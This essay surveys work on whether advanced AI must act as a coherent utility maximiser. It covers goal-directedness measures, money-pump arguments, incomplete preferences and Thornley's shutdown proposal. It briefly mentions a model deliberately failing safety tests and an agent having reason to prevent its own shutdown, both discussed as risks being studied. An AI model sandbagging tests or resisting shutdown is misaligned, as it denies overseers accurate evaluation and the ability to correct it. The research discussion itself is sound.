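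They call the theorem a toy because it leaves out uncertainty, and they acknowledge that the proof fails under uncertainty about the current state. The theorem also depends on how we describe the final state. If the agent in the three rooms has an odometer and its reading counts as part of the state, we can assign 1 to every final state in which the odometer reads zero and 0 to the rest. For an agent that starts with a reading of zero, staying put is then the only optimal policy. In the extreme case, every route leaves its own trace, so no two routes from the starting point lead to the same final state. Any journey is then the best way to reach the final state it ended in. The physical world is full of such traces, so we still need some reason to treat certain final states as equivalent.

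The proof also uses facts that we could not learn by watching the agent once. We have to know what it would do if it started in room 2, even if it always starts in room 1. Shah accepts that a utility description can have content when we know such counterfactual behaviour, but replies that the argument he was criticising relies on no fact about any particular system except that it is intelligent. Knowing counterfactual behaviour is also not enough by itself, because Shah's function already covers the policy's response to every possible history. A utility description becomes informative only when we also restrict the outcomes, as Wentworth and Lorell do.

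### Charging for complexity

Instead of narrowing the domain, we could require the utility function to be simple. Shah's function takes at least as long to write out as the policy, so it doesn't describe the behaviour any more simply. But "win at Go" is much shorter than a list of what to do in every position on the board.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal but sometimes errs. Every possible device and every possible goal gets a prior weight. In the most general version this is 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. If the two kinds of description start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

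P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the weighted average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions and M_d is the same for devices.

Three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrate the idea. Saying that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are a better explanation. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is very hard to describe as a device because it consists of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but it is easy to describe as something that wants to win.

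Their test bed is a grid with a moving triangle and four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons, while a device reacts to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move. Suppose that the triangle, already facing the red balloon, takes ten steps straight towards it across open floor. Here is what their formulas give:

- If it is heading for red and errs with probability ε, ten correct steps have probability (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all values of ε. Each balloon has a weight of 1/4 and the other three contribute almost nothing, so M_g is about 1/44.
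- Averaging over every tendency that a device might have in this situation, to carry on or to turn, makes M_d equal to 1/286.

The probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 87%, but this depends on which devices we considered. If we had given half the weight among devices to an object that keeps going straight, such as a rolling ball, which would leave the same track, the probability would have been about 4%. Longer and more varied behaviour makes the choice of weights matter less, but the definition is still relative to an observer's prior knowledge, a point made in the paper's subtitle.

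Description length also poses a technical difficulty, because any description of a system as an agent becomes a description of it as a device if we add a program that works out the best action for a given goal. That program has a fixed length, so treating a system as an agent can never save more than a fixed number of bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises long computations, which greatly weakens this effect.

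Fernandez proposes a similar test, on which a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximiser. A robot that just twitches fails this test, because a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is shorter than one that models the world and uses that model to select the twitches. He also offers a looser version, on which a system seems goal-directed to you if modelling it as a maximiser is your best way of predicting it. Shah replied that this counts too many systems as goal-directed to support an argument about danger. Many of his relatives have no better model of a laptop than as something pursuing a goal, and they needn't fear that it will take over the world. His objection applies to the looser version but not the strict one, since the shortest program for predicting a laptop doesn't depend on what his relatives know. Another commenter objected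 that applying the strict version to a proposed AI would require us to work out how the AI would behave, and by then we could check directly whether it would deceive us.

### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a matter of degree. They ask how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. Some agents are incompetent, so they consider every level of expected utility that a policy could reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the score of whichever of these model policies predicts best:

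MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | o) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each one, d is the action it takes, o is what it has observed and n is the number of options. The model policy m assigns a probability to each action, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

For example, a mouse might see cheese on its left or right and go towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best model policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The natural logarithm of the probability this policy assigns to the mouse's actual move averages 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, while a mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.69.

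Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, and it shouldn't, because the numbers in a utility function have no fixed zero or unit. A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores 0, as does any system that can't affect what the utility function is about, so our random twitcher is no longer a perfect maximiser. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

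When we don't know a system's utility function, we can search for the one that gives the highest goal-directedness score. But if we allow utility functions over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it produces. They avoid the problem by defining utility over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. However, a system that pursues something we didn't think to measure may then get a low score.

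One experiment scored optimal policies for a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff, where the aim is to reach a goal region at the far end. As the region grew, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But its score stayed high for the best-fitting utility function, which the experiment searched for by training a small neural network. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that valued only those squares fitted it better than the true reward did. Someone who looked only at the behaviour would have inferred a narrower goal than the true one.

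*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) also builds on the work of Orseau and colleagues, and notes that this work was tested only on small grids. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses subtasks to estimate a model's capabilities, then looks at how far the model uses them on the whole task. The subtasks are needed because a model may fail at the whole task through lack of ability. A model that could take many measurements to get an accurate estimate, but takes only a few, is rated less goal-directed.

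### From the description to the mechanism

A good fit can tell us something about what is inside a system, provided the utility function is about things other than the system's actions and still fits when circumstances change. If a mouse finds the cheese wherever we put it, something in the mouse must carry information about where the cheese is. If the cheese was always on the left, we can't tell whether the mouse was after cheese or just turning left until we move the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing a system's situation in this way to separate true goals from spurious ones. Their own measure depends on the situations in which it is taken, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different parts of the environment.

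But even a utility function that fits a system's behaviour very well doesn't show how the system produces that behaviour. AlphaGo's policy network, used without search, maps positions directly to moves, yet the best short description of its play is still that it has the goal of winning.

Behaviour is also a poor guide to which goals are terminal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant target only through certain intermediate variables, it will score at least as high on their measure of goal-directedness for those variables as for the target. For example, if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it will seem by this measure to care about tomorrow at least as much as about next week, even if it values tomorrow only as a means.

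A good fit also doesn't show that the goal is fixed. Orseau and colleagues extend their model so that the triangle can change its target partway through, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. A triangle that heads for the red balloon and later turns towards the blue one can still count as an agent, as long as such switches are rare.

Researchers have therefore begun to study what happens inside models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal representations. It gives two reasons why behaviour alone is not enough to identify a model's goals. Consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal, and a system with the wrong goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that serves those goals.

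## Whether agents with exploitable preferences become consistent

Once we have specified which outcomes an agent cares about, we can ask whether its choices leave it worse off. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a diner who cares only about her pizza topping and her money. She prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions.

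1. The cook is about to serve her a slice with mushrooms. She pays one cent to have pineapple instead.
2. The cook offers to replace the pineapple slice with an onion slice for free. She accepts.
3. The cook offers to replace the onion slice with a mushroom slice, again for free. She accepts.

She now has the mushroom slice she started with and one cent less. This is a dominated strategy, because refusing every trade would have left her with the same slice and the cent. Any of the six ways to rank three toppings without ties would have saved her the cent, so the argument doesn't favour one ranking over another. If it seems harmless for the cook to have the cent instead of the diner, we can replace the cent with the time they spent swapping slices, which both of them lose.

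The diner could escape by thinking ahead. If she knows all three offers are coming, she can see that accepting the onion slice will lead her back to mushrooms. She prefers pineapple to mushrooms, so she stops after the first trade. She has then paid a cent for a slice she likes better than the one she had.

Gustafsson therefore describes a pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* that works on agents with foresight. In the pizza example, the cook announces the whole sequence of offers in advance. The diner can pay a cent to keep her mushroom slice and receive no further offers. If she refuses, the cook will offer to swap it for onions, and if she refuses that too, he will offer pineapple. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take pineapple over mushrooms. So the onion offer is a choice between onions and pineapple, and she would take onions. That makes the opening offer a choice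 between mushrooms for a cent and onions for nothing. She prefers mushrooms, so she pays, even though she could have kept the slice for free by refusing every offer.

### A pump for violations of independence

Yudkowsky builds another money pump from a simplified version of the Allais choices. The agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with a coin toss added, where heads means she gets nothing, so her preferences violate independence.

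A switch determines which prize she will play for if the coin lands tails, and it starts at the certain million. Before the toss, she prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so she pays a cent to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, she prefers the certain million to a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another cent to move it back. She ends up two cents worse off if the coin lands tails, and one cent worse off if it lands heads, than if she had left the switch alone.

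She can avoid this version too by looking ahead, because she can see that she would move the switch back. In Gustafsson's version, fitted to the same numbers, the switch starts at the $5 million gamble and she can pay a cent to lock it there. If she doesn't pay and the coin lands tails, she will be free to move it to the certain million, and she knows she will. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to accepting a 50% chance of $1 million. She prefers a 45% chance of $5 million, even at the cost of a cent, so she pays for the lock, although she could have had the same gamble for free by leaving the switch alone.

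### Sticking to a plan

She pays the cent to protect herself against her own later choice. She wouldn't need to pay if she could decide before the toss to leave the switch alone, and then do so even when the coin had landed tails and the certain million looked better. Philosophers call this resolute choice. A resolute agent follows the plan it adopted even where it would have chosen differently without one. It gets its 45% chance of $5 million without paying, and it still violates independence.

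Resolute choice also protects the diner. With circular preferences, she can't pick the plan with the best result, because for every result there is another she prefers. Gustafsson considers a rule that excludes an option if she prefers some other option both to it and to everything it beats. This excludes mushrooms for a cent, since she prefers free mushrooms both to that and to onions. The rule allows her to plan for any of the three toppings at no charge, and if she keeps to her plan, the cook earns nothing.

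Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent might be resolute, and rejects them all as replies to the money-pump argument. On the simplest account, the agent acts against its own preference when the time comes. He thinks this is irrational, because the preference already takes into account everything the agent cares about. On another account, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, but then the original preferences were a liability it had to get rid of. An agent might instead make itself unable to deviate. Gustafsson replies that this adds an option the original problem did not contain, and that we could attach a large enough penalty to make it unattractive. Finally, the agent might value keeping to its plans for their own sake, but he sees no reason why a past decision should still matter once the reasons for it are gone.

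These replies may be right about rationality, but they don't show that an engineer couldn't build a resolute machine. A program can work out a plan at the start and then carry it out without reconsidering. Gustafsson could say that such a program faces a different problem from an agent that is free to deviate, but the program would still keep its money. In practice, plans go out of date, so a resolute machine has to distinguish news that should change its plan, such as a fire in the kitchen, from a temptation it planned to resist.

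### From rationality to prediction

Gustafsson argues in his book that rationality requires an agent's preferences to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. One of his premises is that if certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, then they are irrational in every situation. It therefore does not matter whether anyone will ever meet the cook. Gustafsson says that his argument against circular preferences does not aim to show that avoiding them is useful.

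The claim that advanced AI will be consistent is a prediction, so supporting it requires identifying a process that removes inconsistency. Whether Gustafsson is right does not settle the question, because people might build irrational machines even if he is right, or build consistent ones for convenience even if he is wrong.

Omohundro's papers of 2007 and 2008 inspired much of the later discussion of this prediction. According to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, his example was a traveller who has circular preferences among the same three cities as in Ngo's round trip and wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. The traveller would waste this time even if nobody tried to exploit those preferences.

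Yudkowsky, in line with Arbital's article, expects strong optimisation to remove only the inconsistencies that people could notice, since perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. He argues that if a powerful AI still goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard even for it, the circles will also be too hard for us to spot, so we may as well treat its preferences as consistent.

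Yudkowsky's conclusion is about how an AI will look to people, and he offers it as an interim answer that holds by default and approximately. It depends on his broader claim that any agent we can't view as maximising expected utility must be following a dominated strategy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes that claim in *There are no coherence theorems*. Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that coherence theorems ought to exist, and refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for an actual theorem.

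A different example of his seems more relevant to AI than the pumps, because no one is trying to exploit the agent. Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he is paying $1 million for a life in one place while refusing to pay about $33,000 for a life in another. By swapping one for the other he would save two more people and have $900,000 left over. In general, if no single price per life fits all of Robert's decisions, he could save more lives with the same money. (The result is only approximate when some of the options are large compared with the budget.)

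Yudkowsky adds that Robert need not have any price in mind. Robert may think it taboo to put a price on life, and adjust his spending until he can't find a way to save anyone else. So even if he removed all the waste, that would show only that a consistent price fits his behaviour.

### Grace's force towards consistency

In a 2021 essay for AI Impacts, Grace makes a weaker claim than Yudkowsky. She grants Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that inconsistency still creates a pressure to change, which she calls a coherence force. This force can act in three ways: an inconsistent agent may have reason to reform itself, its makers may have reason to reform it, and consistent agents may outcompete it.

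The force towards consistency depends on what is happening inside the agent. Grace imagines two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple is happy to sit and talk, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. We would expect the second couple to resolve their argument eventually and drive off.

Her more realistic example is a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the assistant enjoys talking to the gym's sales software. But if it actually wants its user to have a good membership and to keep her money, and weighs these wants differently each time it compares them, it has a reason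 to change how it makes decisions.

Grace also guesses at where such reforms would lead. An agent that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. It will also waste less effort. A company that rotates through three chief executives with different priorities spends much of its effort undoing its own work, and it would get further in some direction if it kept any one of them. Grace concludes that reform usually makes an agent more goal-directed, in the intuitive sense of consistently pushing the world towards certain outcomes, and seldom produces anything like Shah's random twitcher.

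Shah replied to AI Impacts' essay in the comments on LessWrong. He agreed that the argument works for an agent that already cares about reasonably simple things, but said that this assumes goal-directedness from the start. He had been arguing against the idea that a superintelligent system must care about something just because it is superintelligent. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions within its field, would not care about anything, and he doubted that the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

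Grace responded by distinguishing an agent that weakly has goals, because it considers outcomes in some of its decisions, from one that strongly has them, because it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. On her account, the coherence force moves agents from having goals weakly to having them strongly. Shah accepted this. They also agreed that the force probably doesn't act on systems with no goals, and that nobody knows how strongly it acts on other systems.

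Ngo objected in the same discussion that Grace hadn't said what a preference inside an agent is. In a footnote, she suggests that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again defines preferences by behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games. You can prove theorems about health points, and they have some connection with real health, but they won't help you design an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theory of health points would be a great advance if doctors could use it to decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought that using utilities to reason about the design of an AI is like using health points to design a liver. His objection doesn't refute Grace's argument, but it makes the argument hard to test, since we would need to know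 which parts of a system count as its preferences before we could say whether they conflict.

It is also puzzling why an inconsistent agent would want to reform. AI Impacts observes that such an agent might conclude that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a series of exchanges that are each good. The diner prefers free mushrooms to mushrooms for a cent, but she also approves of every step from the first to the second. Her preferences don't determine which of these judgements she should give up. Grace admits that it isn't clear that an inconsistent agent should want to change, but suspects that in practice most would.

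The agent's makers do not face this puzzle, but they may not be aiming for consistency either. Suppose an AI consistently values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and less on other days, while its owner never wants to pay more than $12. The AI's preferences don't contradict each other, but its owner has as much reason to change them as if they did. Makers push an AI towards what they want, which is consistent only as far as their own preferences are.

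### Who does the exploiting

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Bales asks how much all this lets us predict. Harris breaks the prediction down into three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do. Bales rejects all three. His argument against the third is the familiar one that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

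He disputes the claim that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, pointing out that no one has found a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. The nearest thing is Gustafsson's case of an agent that will pay a cent to avoid any risk of some disaster, whether the risk is 10% or one in a trillion. This may be foolish, but the agent gets a lower risk for its cent, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss.

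Bales argues against the claim that AI will avoid exploitation. His first example is company boards, which face fierce competition yet often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director may have a consistent ranking, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If this were ruinous, we would expect competition to have eliminated majority voting. Bales also mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, which suggests that greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater consistency.

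He then weighs the benefits of consistency against its drawbacks. An agent loses money to a money pump only if it meets someone who knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the goods in question. Someone like that could usually cheat the agent in other ways. Satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an agent from fraudsters, who rely on false information, or from skilled investors, who profit from knowing more than other people.

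Consistency also has several costs:

- Effort spent on making an AI's preferences consistent is not available for other improvements, such as teaching it to understand financial markets.
- Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in fine detail. Twenty decisions in a row with ten options each already allow 10²⁰ plans. An agent can describe the world more coarsely or settle for an approximation, but it then misses distinctions that may matter.
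- An AI with circular preferences may not want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that prefers A to C will sometimes pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI regards as paying for something worse.

Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. He still thinks it reasonable to expect some pressure towards consistency, especially in situations that an AI often faces and where exploitation is a serious risk. Grace holds a similar view, and suggests that the pressure may be weak, since humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She warns against reading too much into this, because engineers can change a machine much faster than evolution changes a species.

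Bales's argument is most convincing when the losses depend on an exploiter. It is less convincing for losses like Robert's, which occur whenever an agent divides a limited budget among many uses. An AI that manages a warehouse or a research programme makes such decisions all day, and its owners can measure the waste.

### Repairing one loss at a time

Even where the pressure to become consistent is strong, an agent may be able to relieve it without changing much. A commenter on AI Impacts' essay, romeostevensit, suggested that an agent might add an ad hoc fix for one particular money pump, which would reduce the pressure on it to become consistent in general.

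The diner could adopt a rule of accepting at most one swap per slice. The cook's original scheme then ends with her eating pineapple, which she prefers to mushrooms, at a cost of one cent. This rule doesn't help against Gustafsson's pump, where she pays before any swap, so she also needs a rule against paying for a slice she already has. She then ends up with onions when she would rather have had mushrooms, but the cook can't collect any money from her. Gustafsson would call the second rule irrational if she follows it simply because she dislikes being pumped. It still protects her from the pump, and she still has no ranking of the three toppings.

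Each of these rules covers only the kind of trade it was written for, so if the cook keeps inventing new schemes, the diner will eventually find it easier to decide which topping she likes best than to keep adding rules. Ranking three toppings takes a moment, but an agent that acts in the wider world would have to rank a vast number of outcomes, most of which will never come up in a trade. We should therefore expect an agent under pressure to become consistent about the things it often trades, and to leave its other preferences as they are or cover them with rules.

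Robert's case shows how small repairs can make spending consistent. Whenever he notices that he could save more people by moving money from one use to another, he moves it. When he can't find any more moves like this, a single price per life will fit his spending, although he never set out to find one. That price applies to the hospital's budget, not to how he weighs his work against his family. If he comes to think that saving a child matters more than saving an old man, the same process will give him new prices that are just as consistent.

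## Whether an agent must rank every pair of options

Robert may have no view on whether he would rather have a bigger hospital or more time with his family. Completeness rules this out, because it requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. We can't represent an agent with incomplete preferences as a utility maximiser, even if it avoids trades that would lose it money. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that money pumps give us little reason to expect advanced AI to have complete preferences.

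### Indifference and preferential gaps

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, and that we can tell the two cases apart by slightly improving one of the options. He is answering an argument that any agent's preferences are complete: an agent that has to choose between two things will take one of them, and if it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, we might call it indifferent.

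Suppose a woman can have either of two pots, each containing ten dollars, and is indifferent between them. If we add a dollar to one pot, she will want that one, because any improvement settles the choice when she is indifferent. Now suppose she can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither to the other. If we add a dollar to the egg, she may still prefer neither, though adding a million dollars might lead her to prefer the egg. If the extra dollar doesn't give her a preference, she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

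No utility function fits a preferential gap. If she prefers one option to another exactly when it has the higher number, then any two options between which she has no preference must have the same number. So

u(egg) = u(album) and u(egg + $1) = u(album).

It follows that u(egg + $1) = u(egg). But she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, so u(egg + $1) must be greater than u(egg).

Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows that if we drop completeness from a standard list of axioms, a set of expected-utility functions represents the agent's preferences, rather than a single function. The set is convex, so it contains every weighted average of its members. The woman's set might include one function that gives the egg 10 and the album 5, and another that gives the egg 5 and the album 10, with a dollar adding 0.01 in both. She prefers one option to another when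 every function in the set ranks it higher. Every function ranks the egg with the dollar above the egg alone, but some rank the album above both and others rank it below both.

### A pump for incomplete preferences

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents like this in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The woman starts with A.

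1. A dealer offers her B in exchange for A. She has no preference between them, so she might accept.
2. The dealer then offers her A− in exchange for B. She has no preference here either, so she might accept again.

She now has the egg without the dollar, although she could have kept both. But her preferences don't require her to make either trade, and declining either one avoids the loss. Thornley proposes a rule that guarantees she avoids it: never choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Once she has given up A, she must refuse A− and keep the album.

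He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance which trades she will be offered, and that she can predict her later choices and take them into account now. If she lacked that knowledge or foresight, we could blame a loss on that rather than on her preferences.

Given these assumptions, the rule never makes her act against a preference. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule excludes B if she prefers A to B. This would make her act against a preference only if she also preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, she would prefer A to C as well, so she would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A and kept A. When there are more options, anything worse than an excluded option is also excluded, so the rule never forbids an option that she prefers to one it allows.

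Thornley's rule therefore avoids Gustafsson's main complaint about resolute agents, that they act against their own preferences. Gustafsson's other complaint, that a past decision shouldn't matter once the reasons for it are gone, still applies. If the woman is choosing between the album and the plain egg for the first time, she may take either, but if she has already turned down the egg with a dollar, she may take only the album. Whether or not that is irrational, a program could follow the rule by keeping a record of what it has turned down.

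The dispute affects the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. One commenter under Thornley's post tried to construct a pump for transitivity without that assumption. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take C, then pay a cent to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It ends up with A but is two cents poorer than if it had chosen A initially. Thornley answered that an agent with foresight would see that taking C leads to A minus two cents, and would take A. He accepted that a similar pump works if the agent is indifferent between A and C. That agent pays a dollar to go from C to B and another to go from B to A, then accepts one dollar to go back to C.

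### The Complete Class Theorem

Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky offered as a genuine coherence theorem, does involve dominated strategies. It applies to policies for choosing actions when the agent doesn't fully know its circumstances. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, no available policy dominates the agent's policy if and only if that policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the circumstances.

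For example, suppose you must decide what to carry before you know the weather:

| | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 4 | 2 |
| Sunhat | 1 | 5 |
| Heavy coat | 3 | 1 |

The umbrella dominates the coat, so the coat has lower expected utility whatever the chance of rain. The umbrella is the best choice if the chance of rain is at least 50%, and the sunhat is best if it is at most 50%. In general, we can treat each available policy, including those that randomise, as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in each circumstance. If no available policy dominates a given policy, we can draw a line (or a plane, with more circumstances) that separates it from all the points that would dominate it, and the slope gives us the probabilities.

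Thornley objects that the theorem takes the numbers in the table for granted by assuming that the agent's preferences in each circumstance are complete and transitive. If you had a preferential gap between being dry and having your hands free, we couldn't fill in the table, so there would be no points and no line to draw. The theorem can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences follows a dominated strategy, because it doesn't apply to that agent.

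Yudkowsky replied under the post that he could supply the missing assumptions. The usual circle of trades would establish transitivity. To establish completeness, he would take any two goods the agent couldn't compare and swap them in whichever direction helped complete a circle, and the agent would have no reason to object. Thornley answered that the circle of trades rules out only circular preferences, while transitivity requires more, and that an agent following his rule would refuse some of the swaps.

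Yudkowsky then said that what matters is whether an agent is dominated, not whether a utility function represents it. He argued that a rock also escapes the theorem, because it has no preferences, but nobody would call it a counterexample. He asked for a concrete case of something powerful that steers the future, isn't dominated, and can't be viewed as maximising expected utility. Thornley replied that we can represent a rock as indifferent to everything, and so as having complete preferences. Thornley's own example was an agent, as powerful as you like, with preferential gaps among options like A, A− and B.

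Another commenter compared two agents that collect apples and bananas. The first follows Thornley's rule and prefers one basket to another only if it has at least as much of each fruit and more of at least one. The second maximises a utility function equal to the number of apples or the number of bananas, whichever is smaller. The commenter asked what competitive advantage the second agent would have if both were highly intelligent. This seems the right question, because a trader can't take fruit from the first agent for nothing as long as that agent foresees the trades.

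A critic objected that an agent with one preferential gap is almost an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley agreed, but noted that an agent can have any number of gaps and may then behave very differently. He also thought that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without really understanding it, might well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximiser. He mainly disputed the idea that an agent without a utility function at the start will come under pressure to acquire one.

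### Committees and contracts

Wentworth has argued on both sides of that question. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he imagined an agent that never trades an anchovy pizza for a mushroom pizza, or a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one. No utility function over toppings fits this behaviour, but the agent loses nothing by it. He proposed viewing such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. He was most interested in financial markets, where each trader might maximise utility even though the market as a whole doesn't.

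Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, later convinced him that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, explain why with an example in which John and David must share a pizza. Their utilities are:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

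John and David receive several random offers to replace whatever pizza they have, and accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so each could gain by giving up his veto if the other does the same.

The contract's terms must leave both John and David better off. Suppose that John's concession would turn 10 pizzas in every hundred from mushroom to anchovy, and David's would turn 30 from anchovy to pepperoni. If both always gave way, David would lose more from the second change than he gained from the first. They can fix this by rolling a die when they sign, so that David gives up his veto with a probability of one third. On average, 10 pizzas then change from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. Overall, this replaces 10 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni,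 which they both prefer.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a bargain of this kind is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. The plain egg, the egg with a dollar and the album fit this pattern. Preferences without this pattern already fit a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent that has them gains by its own standards if it commits to a more complete ranking.

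Wentworth and Lorell mention several weaknesses in their argument. John and David might disagree about which offers are likely, and so might not find terms that suit both. A pizza can also be worth more as something to trade than as something to eat, and its value may change as time runs out. Finally, John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this difference may be realistic if a designer, evolution or gradient descent shapes an agent's preferences beforehand. If they are right, training could complete an agent's preferences even if the agent never thought about contracts.

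In a comment under *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the argument considers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. Suppose the dealer's trades run in the opposite direction, so the woman starts with the plain egg. The dealer offers her the album for it and, if she accepts, will then offer her the egg plus a dollar for the album. If she trades only for things she prefers to what she has, she refuses the first offer and never gets the dollar. But she can get it without ranking the album against the egg, by looking ahead and accepting the first offer because it leads to the egg plus a dollar.

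Thornley's rule, taken literally, doesn't require the agent to accept, because it covers only options she has already turned down. It keeps her from losing the dollar in the original money pump but doesn't ensure that she gains one here. To ensure that, she has to compare whole plans and reject any that leads to a worse outcome than another plan would.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) formally defends incomplete preferences against the claim that they make agents play dominated strategies. He presents theorems showing that a particular way of choosing guarantees that an agent could not have done better, given its knowledge and values. He assumes nothing about how large or complicated the sequence of decisions is.

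Critics of such proposals worry about "trammelling", in which an agent's earlier choices gradually restrict its later ones until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. A commenter under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's proposal merely makes all the trammelling happen at the start. This seems true of any single plan. Once the woman decides to aim for the album, she acts like someone who prefers albums to eggs. But she might aim for the egg next time, and adding a dollar to either option still wouldn't settle her choice. Her preferences remain incomplete from one plan to the next, and she loses nothing by leaving them that way. An agent that plans ahead therefore has no need of the bargain that Wentworth and Lorell describe, though it would attract an agent that trades one step at a time.

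### Training a preferential gap

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences so that people can switch them off. An agent that prefers a longer trajectory to a shorter one has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and one that prefers the shorter trajectory has a reason to cause it. Making the agent indifferent doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a coin-collecting robot is indifferent between a long trajectory with three coins and a short one with two, and also between the same long trajectory and a short one with one coin. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it must be indifferent between two coins and one, so it has no reason to do its job. Thornley therefore wants an agent with preferences between trajectories of the same length and preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths.

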